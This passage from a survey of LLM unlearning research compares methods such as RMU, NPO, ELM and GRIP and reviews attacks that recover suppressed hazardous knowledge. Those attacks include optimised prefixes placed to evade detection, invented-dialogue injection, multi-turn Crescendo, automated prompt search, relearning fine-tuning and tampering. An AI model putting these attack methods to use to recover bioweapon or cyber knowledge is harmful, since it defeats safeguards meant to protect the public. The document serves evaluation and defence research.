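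Fan and colleagues introduced SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model and instead adjusts for answer length. They argue that NPO wastes training on answers the original model had barely learned, because it lowers their probability relative to π₀ too. But the comparison also helps keep the model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the original and lose much of their general ability, even with a retain loss.

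Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations rather than outputs. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose first version pushed activations on hazardous text towards those of a "novice". In the later form, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, the target is a fixed random vector:

RMU loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

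Here h is the model's activations at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activations there, u is the random direction and c sets its size. The first term trains the layer to produce noise when the text concerns the forgotten subject. The second term, the retain loss, keeps the activations close to the original model's on other text. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because unlearning worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. The retain loss therefore did little to preserve knowledge of harmless biology closely related to the hazardous kind.

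ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), trains a model to match an altered version of its own predictions. It compares the model's next-token probabilities after an "expert" prefix and after a "novice" one, then lowers the probability of the tokens that indicate expertise. Further loss terms protect other knowledge and fluency. When the researchers used random targets instead, the model forgot some of the material but wrote incoherent text.

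### Attacks in 2024

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning it on text in which generic words replaced the books' own terms. It was one of the first models to be tested broadly. Their main measure, "familiarity", fell by 77 percent, based on GPT-4's judgments of how well the model continued passages about the books.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that jailbreak prompts and prompts containing summaries or the opening lines of the first book raised familiarity only modestly. Changing the kind of question made much more difference. The unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books and nearly as well on two-choice questions. The fine-tuning had taught it to avoid the books' vocabulary when continuing a passage, which is much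 the same thing that familiarity measured. The model had also become less familiar with related subjects such as English mythology.

Later work mostly used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the benchmark published with RMU. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Testers usually take as the answer whichever letter the model gives the highest probability, so refusing to answer cannot lower the score.

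*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompting raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750 percent. A relative gain that large requires a starting accuracy of about 5 percent or less, so the figure reflects the low starting point as well as the amount recovered.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used optimised text to attack versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. Earlier researchers had found that GCG, the token-swapping search, did not work against RMU. GCG normally adds its text after the question, but an RMU model starts adding noise to its activations as soon as it detects hazardous content. Łucki and colleagues therefore put the text before the question and optimised it to stop the model detecting the hazardous subject. They also gave early tokens more weight in the search.

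A single prefix, optimised on six questions, raised the RMU model's accuracy on the whole biology set from 29.9 to 53.9 percent. The original model scored 64.4 percent. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 29.5 to 46.0 percent for the NPO model, and from 27.9 to 49.0 percent for a model trained with DPO to refuse such questions. RMU therefore gave less protection against this attack than ordinary refusal training did.

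Picking the right letter on a multiple-choice question is easier than giving useful help. The best prefixes did not always restore coherent conversation, and when a prefix got the RMU model to discuss the questions, its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The recovered accuracy still shows that the knowledge was in the weights, because a prompt doesn't change them.

### WMDP++: attacks and safe neighbouring questions

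*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) extends the WMDP benchmark. The extended version, WMDP++, tests models on the hazardous questions both directly and with adversarial attacks, and adds safe questions close to the forgotten subject.

They tested Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each forgetting step that would interfere with the retain set. The attack score is the highest accuracy under any of three attacks. One is the optimised prefix of Łucki and colleagues, which requires the model's weights and a copy of the original model. The other two require only sending messages. Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) inserts an invented earlier conversation in which the model agreed to comply, and Crescendo works up to the question over five turns.

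To create the safe questions, the researchers sorted the hazardous questions in each domain into 25 topics and had GPT-5.2 write four harmless expert-level questions on each topic. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The original models answered 96 to 100 percent of the safe questions correctly, so the questions were probably easier than intended. With 100 questions per domain, a difference of a few percentage points means little.

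The table shows accuracy in percent. Lower scores are better in the "direct" and "attack" columns, and higher scores are better in the "safe" columns.

| Model and method | Biology, direct | Biology, attack | Biology, safe | Cyber, direct | Cyber, attack | Cyber, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 100 | 44.4 | – | 97 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 25 |
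| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 38 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 77 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 | 27.6 | 38.7 | 35 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 98 | 41.8 | – | 96 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 47 | 30.4 | 31.8 | 46 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 28 | 29.3 | 34.9 | 35 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 26 | 32.5 | 36.8 | 56 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 67 | 34.0 | 33.5 | 62 |
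| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 36 | 25.0 | 34.5 | 30 |

On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO scored almost the same on direct biology questions, at 25.0 and 26.1 percent. With the attack prefix, RMU reached 28.1 percent and SimNPO 60.1 percent, so the prefix restored about four fifths of what SimNPO had appeared to remove. The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret because the original models scored less than 20 points above chance, so there was little to remove or recover.

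Damage to the model may explain part of RMU's resistance on Llama-3-8B, because a model that can no longer answer biology questions will resist any attack meant to make it answer them. The model's score on the safe biology questions fell from 100 to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. Its score fell from 60.1 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and from 74.7 to 37.9 percent on MMLU's school and college biology questions.

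After RMU, Zephyr-7B kept nearly all its general ability. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.7 to 57.6 percent, and its school and college biology score from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. It also had the lowest biology score under attack, so RMU's resistance does not depend on damaging the whole model. But it lost 51 points on the safe questions, which the MMLU scores don't show. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an effect that may explain this loss, in which unlearned models can start to treat words from the forget set as triggers that spoil harmless answers too.

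Low scores on safe questions do not prove that the knowledge is gone either. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr-7B answered 28 percent of the safe biology questions correctly, but 93 percent when the prompt included a few solved examples of the same kind, so much of the apparent damage was also suppression. With RMU, another unlearning method, the same examples lowered the score from 47 to 25 percent.

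In both domains, Zephyr-7B unlearned with SimNPO scores lower under attack than on direct questions (41.4 against 45.6 percent in biology). The attack text itself must have reduced accuracy. Because the attack score leaves out the direct question, the model's highest known score in biology is the direct-question score of 45.6 percent.

DIA and Crescendo seem to have done this often. On Llama-3-8B, neither raised any method's biology score above 26 percent, and Diamant and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively safe from people without full access. But some scores match exactly. In biology, SimNPO scored 24.67 percent under both attacks, and RMU scored the same after each of two sets of solved examples. In cybersecurity, RMU scored 26.57 percent on direct questions and under both attacks, and SimNPO scored the same under both attacks.

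A model that answered every question with the same letter would produce this pattern, whatever it knew. The optimised prefix raised SimNPO on Llama-3-8B to 60.1 percent, so that model did know more. A score near chance under DIA or Crescendo is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. The clearest exception to the poor results of DIA and Crescendo was ELM on Zephyr-7B, where Crescendo reached 54.1 percent and the optimised prefix only 49.3 percent.

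### Attackers that refine their prompts

DIA follows a fixed script, and Crescendo can only switch between prepared messages. An attacker could instead write new prompts based on the model's replies. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an evolutionary search that uses only the model's replies or, for multiple-choice questions, its probabilities for the options.

For each question, a second language model writes up to 1,500 variants. The search scores each variant by how close it comes to producing the forgotten answer, then keeps the best 20 and rewrites them. The rewriting model makes only small changes to the wording of prompts that scored well, but tries a completely different approach for those that scored badly. After five rounds, the search has tried up to 4,220 prompts.

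The researchers tested this on 100 WMDP biology questions, using versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and on 400 questions from TOFU, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned the facts from that fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of questions answered, first with the original question, then with the best of 1,000 random replies without refinement, and finally with the full search.

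| Method | TOFU, plain | TOFU, 1,000 replies | TOFU, search | WMDP, plain | WMDP, 1,000 replies | WMDP, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| RMU | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 | – | – | – |
| AltPO (rewards a false alternative answer) | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.0 | – | – | – |
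| UNDIAL (imitates altered output probabilities) | – | – | – | 26 | 51 | 85 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 0.5 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer | 0 | 4.8 | 22.0 | 28 | 58 | 69 |

The TOFU figures are the stronger evidence because the judge model counted a reply only if it contained the answer or a close paraphrase, and answers about an invented person are hard to guess. For SimNPO, repeated sampling alone raised the rate from 2 to 45 percent, so anyone who asked often enough could recover much of the knowledge.

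The WMDP figures need a control. A question counts as recovered if any of the 4,220 prompts makes the correct letter the most likely one. A model that knew nothing and guessed afresh at each wording would have a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The 93 percent for "I don't know" fine-tuning could therefore come from knowledge, from answers that change easily with the wording, or both.

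Gradient ascent with a retain loss has the lowest rates on both tests, but this may again be partly because it damages the model. In one published example, a model trained this way answers a plain TOFU question with a long run of line breaks.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues published a similar attack in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, applied four unlearning methods and then tried to recover the answers to 40 questions about two authors. Their eight kinds of prompt included role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical settings and text for the model to complete. A second model rewrote the prompts that failed, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

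On average, the attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against NPO, 74.7 percent against SimNPO, 75.3 percent against AltPO and 84.3 percent against RMU, compared with 87.5 percent against the model before unlearning. Yet SimNPO had scored 0.999 out of 1 on the standard TOFU measure of similarity to a model that had never seen the two authors. That measure is a p-value, and with only 40 questions, a high p-value may just mean that there was too little data to detect a difference.

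The attack rates are probably too high as well. "Direct" prompts, which add little beyond a request for a factual answer, succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 percent of the time, so most of the measured leakage needed hardly any attack. A person checked ten replies and found the judge's verdict correct for seven. One reply gave the wrong occupations for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. The RMU model described a novelist as an expert on computer programming and scored 0.213, just enough to count as a leak. Some leaks were real. For example, SimNPO reproduced one author's birthplace exactly.

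Translating the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95 percent of cases, but that test measured leaks differently, by word overlap with a reference answer. No leaks appeared in Arabic, Japanese or Hindi. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would have scored about zero.

### Hints in the prompt

A prompt can also supply the answer that it appears to recover. Diamant and colleagues dropped one attack, PAIR, for this reason. The model that rewrites the prompt sometimes put the answer into the introduction. They added a check for that, but the rewriting model also gave indirect clues, such as mentioning the general process that the question asked for, and they could not reliably filter these out.

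REBEL has the same weakness. The model that writes its prompts is given the correct answer and told not to reveal it. On multiple-choice questions, it is also told to argue against the strongest wrong option and, when the tested model is undecided, to add keywords specific to the right one. Such a prompt could lead even a model never trained on the subject to the right answer.

In one published TOFU example, the rewritten prompts name the city that the model was supposed to have forgotten, so their success adds no evidence that the model still knew it. The model had already given that city in reply to the plain question, so the knowledge was still there. In a WMDP example, the rewritten question asks about a different effect from the original, so choosing the right letter doesn't show that the model could answer the original question.

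Solved questions in a prompt can teach a model some of the subject, so better answers after in-context examples don't necessarily show that the knowledge survived unlearning. In WMDP++, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM rose from 26.6 percent on the hazardous biology questions to 39.7 percent after other hazardous questions with answers, 47.1 percent after safe questions on neighbouring topics, and 55.8 percent after school and college biology questions. The most closely related examples helped least, which suggests that the examples weren't teaching the answers. Ordinary biology questions may instead have put the model into a state in which it answered normally.

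This objection applies least to the optimised prefix. The same prefix goes before all 1,273 biology questions, and with it, Llama-3-8B unlearned with SimNPO answered about 430 more of them correctly. A short passage chosen using a handful of questions can't contain hundreds of unrelated answers. The prefix could improve how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general, but that would not help a model that did not know the biology.

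To test whether prompts written separately for each question recover erased knowledge, researchers can run the same search on a model that never had that knowledge. TOFU makes this easy because its standard measure already requires a model trained without the forgotten authors. Neither Rybak and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report attacking such a model, so it is unclear how much of their success rates comes from recovering knowledge.

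### Which methods hold up

In all three 2026 studies, most methods looked worse under attack than on ordinary tests. In WMDP++ and the REBEL tests, methods with similar scores on ordinary questions also differed widely under attack. Gupta and colleagues found no such spread among NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, which all scored above 0.91 on the standard TOFU measure and had attack success rates within three points of each other. The studies also differ on which methods are more resistant.

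Results differ on whether SimNPO or NPO leaks more. SimNPO leaked more on Llama-3-8B biology in WMDP++ (60.1 against 54.2 percent) and on TOFU in the REBEL tests (60.0 against 36.3 percent), but less on WMDP biology in the REBEL tests (33 against 60 percent). Gupta and colleagues found them almost equal. Models unlearned with the same method can also differ considerably, depending on how strongly the researchers applied it and where they stopped. SimNPO on Zephyr-7B still answered 45.6 percent of the biology questions when asked directly, so it had unlearned much less in the first place.

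RMU had the lowest attack scores of any method in WMDP++, for both models and both domains, and the second lowest on TOFU in the REBEL tests. But in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, it had the highest attack success rate of the four methods. The judge in those tests accepted some wrong answers, which may account for part of that rate.

Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues both downloaded the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and used the optimised-prefix attack on WMDP biology. The first group reached 53.9 percent and the second 36.4 percent. Since the weights were the same, the second group's search must have missed prefixes that work, and RMU's low attack scores elsewhere in WMDP++ could be too low for the same reason.

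## Does the behaviour return when the weights or the routing are changed?

The behaviour usually returns. After most standard unlearning methods, a few steps of further training bring back much of the lost knowledge, often far more than the best prompts found so far. Changing the weights also avoids a weakness of prompt attacks, which can fail simply because the search missed a prompt that works. But further training can also teach the model the knowledge again, so testers need some way to show that it was still there beforehand.

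### How a relearning attack works

A relearning attack has four steps:

1. The tester copies the unlearned model and measures its accuracy on the forgotten subject.
2. The tester chooses training text. It can come from the forget set itself, from harmless writing on a neighbouring subject, or from something unrelated.
3. The tester trains the copy on this text for a limited number of steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Several runs use different learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights.
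4. The tester measures accuracy again and keeps the best result.

The simplest score is the number of training steps or examples needed before accuracy returns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this score has no baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, it is unclear whether 50 is few enough to show that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. Training on more of the forget set strengthens the attack, but also makes the training text more likely to contain the answers.

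Training on unrelated text avoids the second problem. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reports that it almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method, LLMU. The model could not have learned answers about hazardous biology from such text, so it must have kept them.

### Testing on facts that the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger found a way to retrain a model on an unlearned subject without including the test answers in the training data. They collected facts that cannot be inferred from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both sets. The attacker then trains the model on T and tests it on V.

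For example, T might include the release of Pac-Man in 1980, and V the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Learning the first date does not help anyone work out the second. If training on T improves the model's accuracy on V, the training must have undone some suppression that covered both sets. A model that had lost the facts in V would stay near chance on them however long the attacker trained it on T.

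The developer therefore wants the unlearning method U that does best against the strongest attack A:

minimise over U: maximum over A of E[ accuracy on V of A(U(θ), T) ]

Here θ is the original weights, U has access to both sets, and the average is over random splits.

The test approximates a stricter definition, under which a fact is gone from the weights if a different fact would not have led to predictably different weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. After perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero.

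Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama-3-8B: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. The main results cover only models that kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy on other material.

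The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, this rate was at least 88 percent with every method. These facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it does not subtract guessing. If the original model scored 65 percent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean that the attacked model scored about 57 percent. Guessing alone gives 25 percent, so the attack would have recovered about 32 of the 40 points above guessing, or 80 percent of the knowledge.

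Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 percent, training on T still recovered much of V. A model can therefore seem too damaged to answer anything while its weights still contain the answers.

The results differed for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for invented people. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35 percent. If the model originally knew nearly all the birth years, guessing alone would give about 25 percent, so for those two methods the attack recovered little beyond what guessing would. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the change easier to reverse. Tests such as TOFU, which also rely on fine-tuned facts, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it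 is for knowledge from pretraining.

An earlier version of this experiment seemed to show recovery after those two methods too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. With unique names, the attack no longer recovered most of the facts after either method.

Deeb and Roger also attacked a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its highest score across several settings was 31.2 percent, which is close to chance given the size of the test and the selection of the best setting. They had no such control for the pretraining facts, so those results depend on the questions being independent. To get independent questions, they discarded about three quarters of WMDP.

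In a harder test of the attack, the researchers hid some people's birthdays while training the model to retain other people's. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35 percent, and the attack raised it to 83 percent. But the researchers expect that the attack could miss knowledge if the model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network. The method also does not suit skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks improves performance on others.

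### What tampering reveals about prompt attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks on weights and activations with attacks that use only prompts. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions from each training run, and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They tested each model against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, changing activations and pruning (deleting the least important weights).

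The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP biology questions for the version of each model that best combined forgetting with general ability. The last column gives the quality of written answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
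| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU trained against changed activations | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise (turns activations on harmful text into noise) | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR (trained against simulated fine-tuning) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J (removes chosen directions from activations) | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

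Only the TAR model resisted tampering, and it could barely write a coherent answer. Tampering raised the other models' accuracy by 31 to 47 points, while the best prompt attack raised it by 1 to 14 points.

Recovery was also fast. A single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on such text is very unlikely to have taught a model hundreds of specialised answers. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.

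These results clearly matter if people can download a model or fine-tune it through a service. Their relevance is less obvious when users can only send prompts. Che and colleagues found that the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tried a prompt attack that AISI had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

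Fine-tuning can therefore give a rough upper estimate of how much prompts will recover, though a new attack could exceed it. The estimate is often far too high. With representation rerouting, fine-tuning recovered 40 points, while the best prompt attack recovered only 2. Some of that gap may come from weak prompt searches, since different groups have obtained very different scores from the same RMU model.

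Milder kinds of tampering were better at predicting which models prompt attacks would succeed on. Changing activations, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text tended to succeed more on models where prompt attacks also did well. Including tampering results in a statistical model with four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt success from 0.77 to 0.83. Most of the 65 models are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so the evidence is weaker than that number would suggest.

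Tampering success on WMDP only weakly predicted how the models would do on AISI's own biology questions after the researchers accounted for the models' ordinary WMDP scores. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of most prompt attacks, but it did predict the success of one multi-turn attack.

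If users can only prompt a model, a failed fine-tuning attack would be good evidence that the model is protected. A successful attack shows that the weights still contain the knowledge, so safety depends on nobody finding a prompt that recovers it. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. These attacks used at most a few dozen forward and backward passes, while GCG needed at least 5,120 forward passes. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many such attacks and defences in one toolkit, with standard measures of harmful output and general ability.

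### Routing around the knowledge

In some networks, unlearning can hide knowledge by changing which parts of the network run. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. A small component called a router scores the experts for every token and runs only the highest-scoring ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, each layer has 128 experts and runs eight of them per token.

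An unlearning method can lower its loss on forbidden text by changing the experts that hold the knowledge or by routing the text to other experts. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, argue that training favours rerouting because a small change to the router affects every expert in the layer. They measured the change in routing by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning by the number chosen at either time. With four standard unlearning methods, this overlap fell from 1 to between 0.21 and 0.45 on text the model was supposed to retain. At 0.21, only about three of the eight chosen experts are the same.

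Zhu and colleagues recorded which experts the original model used for each hazardous cybersecurity question, then made the unlearned model use the same experts to test what knowledge remained in them. They tested only questions whose routing had changed. The table shows accuracy in percent (guessing gives 25), along with the results of two prompt attacks.

| Unlearning | New routing | Old routing forced | Prompt with five solved examples | Question rewritten as a poem |
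|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the router | 26 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| SEUF (penalises router changes and updates one expert) | 25 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| GRIP | 24 | 27 | 28 | 29 |

With no limit on the router, running the old experts again raised accuracy by 11 points, so their weights still held some usable knowledge that the routing after unlearning did not reach. Eleven points may be a large share of the original knowledge, since the smaller models in WMDP++ started less than 20 points above chance on cybersecurity.

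Ordinary prompts recovered about as much accuracy as forced routing did. They may have sent the questions back to the old experts or worked in some other way, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

GRIP prevents most of this rerouting by limiting changes to the router. For text in the retain set, the router must give the same score to each expert it chose before unlearning, and it can't raise another expert's score enough to replace one of them. The same router weights handle the forget set, so the limit also makes it harder to send forbidden text to other experts. Adding GRIP to RMU raised accuracy on general knowledge from 35 to 65 percent, compared with about 70 percent before unlearning.

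Applying the limit throughout training makes unlearning take 1.71 times as long. A single correction afterwards reduces that to 1.21 times. Freezing the router did not work, because unlearning changed the activations that reached it from earlier layers. With the router frozen, overlap was still only 0.57, and accuracy on general knowledge was 32 percent.

GRIP's good results against forced routing and prompts do not show that it would survive a relearning attack, because neither changes the weights.

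### Unlearning that resists further training

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, covers no gradient-based method that reliably produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forgotten data. Several newer methods are designed to make relearning harder, even if they do not meet that standard.

Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains against the worst small change to the weights:

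minimise over θ: [ maximum of L_f(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ] + λ × L_r(θ)

L_f is the forget loss, which rises when the forbidden knowledge returns, and L_r is the retain loss. The inner maximization finds the change δ, no larger than ρ, that restores the most forbidden knowledge. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that unlearning holds after that change. In practice, training approximates the worst δ with one step along the gradient, which roughly doubles the computation on the forget set.

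The objective covers only changes up to size ρ, and an attacker can make larger ones. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that sharpness-aware training gave inconsistent protection and often reduced general ability.

TAR, from the table of tampering results, replaces the small change δ with a simulated fine-tuning attack. In the version that Che and colleagues trained, each training step included 16 steps by the simulated attacker, so training took a lot of compute. That version also gave poor written answers. Deeb and Roger tested a public model protected by RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning. After they searched more widely over learning rates and training lengths, their attack raised the protected model's accuracy to that of the original model with the same fine-tuning.

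Xiao and colleagues propose choosing more carefully which parts of the activations to change. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change.

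Their simplified theory predicts how much of the change along component k an attack reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × n)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, n is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If an attack has reversed 99 percent of the change along one component, it will have reversed less than 5 percent along another component with a hundredth of the variance.

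Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss. This adds little computation, since it requires one analysis of the activations before training and a simple projection during training. They tested MCU with the T and V split, alone and together with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from the training gradients.

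A comparison is fair only if the models have forgotten equally at the start, because a model that forgot less has less to recover. The starting scores are within one point of each other in only four of the 12 main comparisons. The table shows accuracy on V in percent.

| Test and base method | Before attack, without MCU | Before attack, with MCU | After attack, without MCU | After attack, with MCU |
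|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 28.7 | 28.8 | 54.6 | 53.9 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 29.1 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1 | 22.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Dates, RMU and CIR | 30.7 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 33.7 |

MLP Breaking trains the outputs of MLP layers to be at right angles to their original values. In these matched comparisons, MCU lowered the score after the attack by only 0.7 to 3.7 points. V has so few questions that differences of this size could be due to chance.

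About half of the most striking improvement in the paper comes from a difference in starting scores. For cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR reduced the gain from relearning from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but the model without MCU started at 20.2 percent, below chance, and the one with MCU started at 25.9 percent.

CIR seems to provide more of the protection. On biology, it lowered MLP Breaking's score after the attack from 58.8 to 29.7 percent, while general knowledge stayed close to its original level. The best combined method ended at 26.4 percent, which is near chance and much better than earlier methods. Xiao and colleagues leave tests with jailbreaks and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) to future work.

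### Starting from fresh weights

Distillation avoids keeping the old weights by training one network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed a capability with ordinary unlearning, then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, so it picked up the desired behaviour without inheriting the weights that held the suppressed capability.

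"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" reports attempts to remove Korean from a small model trained on English and Korean, and multiplication and division from one trained on arithmetic. In both cases, student models distilled from the unlearned models relearned the lost capability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained without the unwanted data.

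Training a student from scratch is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues mixed the unlearned weights with random noise before distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the size of the noise. A higher α makes relearning harder but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, this method was as hard to reverse as training without the unwanted data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

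How much protection distillation gives depends on the teacher. On arithmetic, the teacher made with RMU solved only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8 percent of the forbidden ones. Distilling it gave less protection than distilling a better teacher. Distillation also copies any forbidden behaviour that still appears in the teacher's outputs. The language experiment used a model of only 100 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also report greater resistance on WMDP, but they measure resistance through relearning, which does not cover every prompt attack.

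Developers can also leave the unwanted data out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about hazardous biology from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. A more precise version sent those documents to a classifier and used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

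The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the post-training defences they tested, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent on WMDP biology, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would work on a much more capable model.

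Filtering takes little compute, but it has to happen before training. Applying it to an existing model means training a new one, which took 550 billion tokens in this experiment. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with hazardous information in the prompt.

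### Does fast relearning prove that the knowledge was there?

Lee and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that matching outputs is not enough to show that a capability has been removed. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until their output probabilities were almost identical on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

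All three models behaved almost identically before this fine-tuning, so the difference must come from their weights. Lee and colleagues conclude that the first model had kept a latent ability to use Korean. Testers who only compare a model's outputs with those of a never-trained model can therefore conclude too early that a behaviour has been removed.

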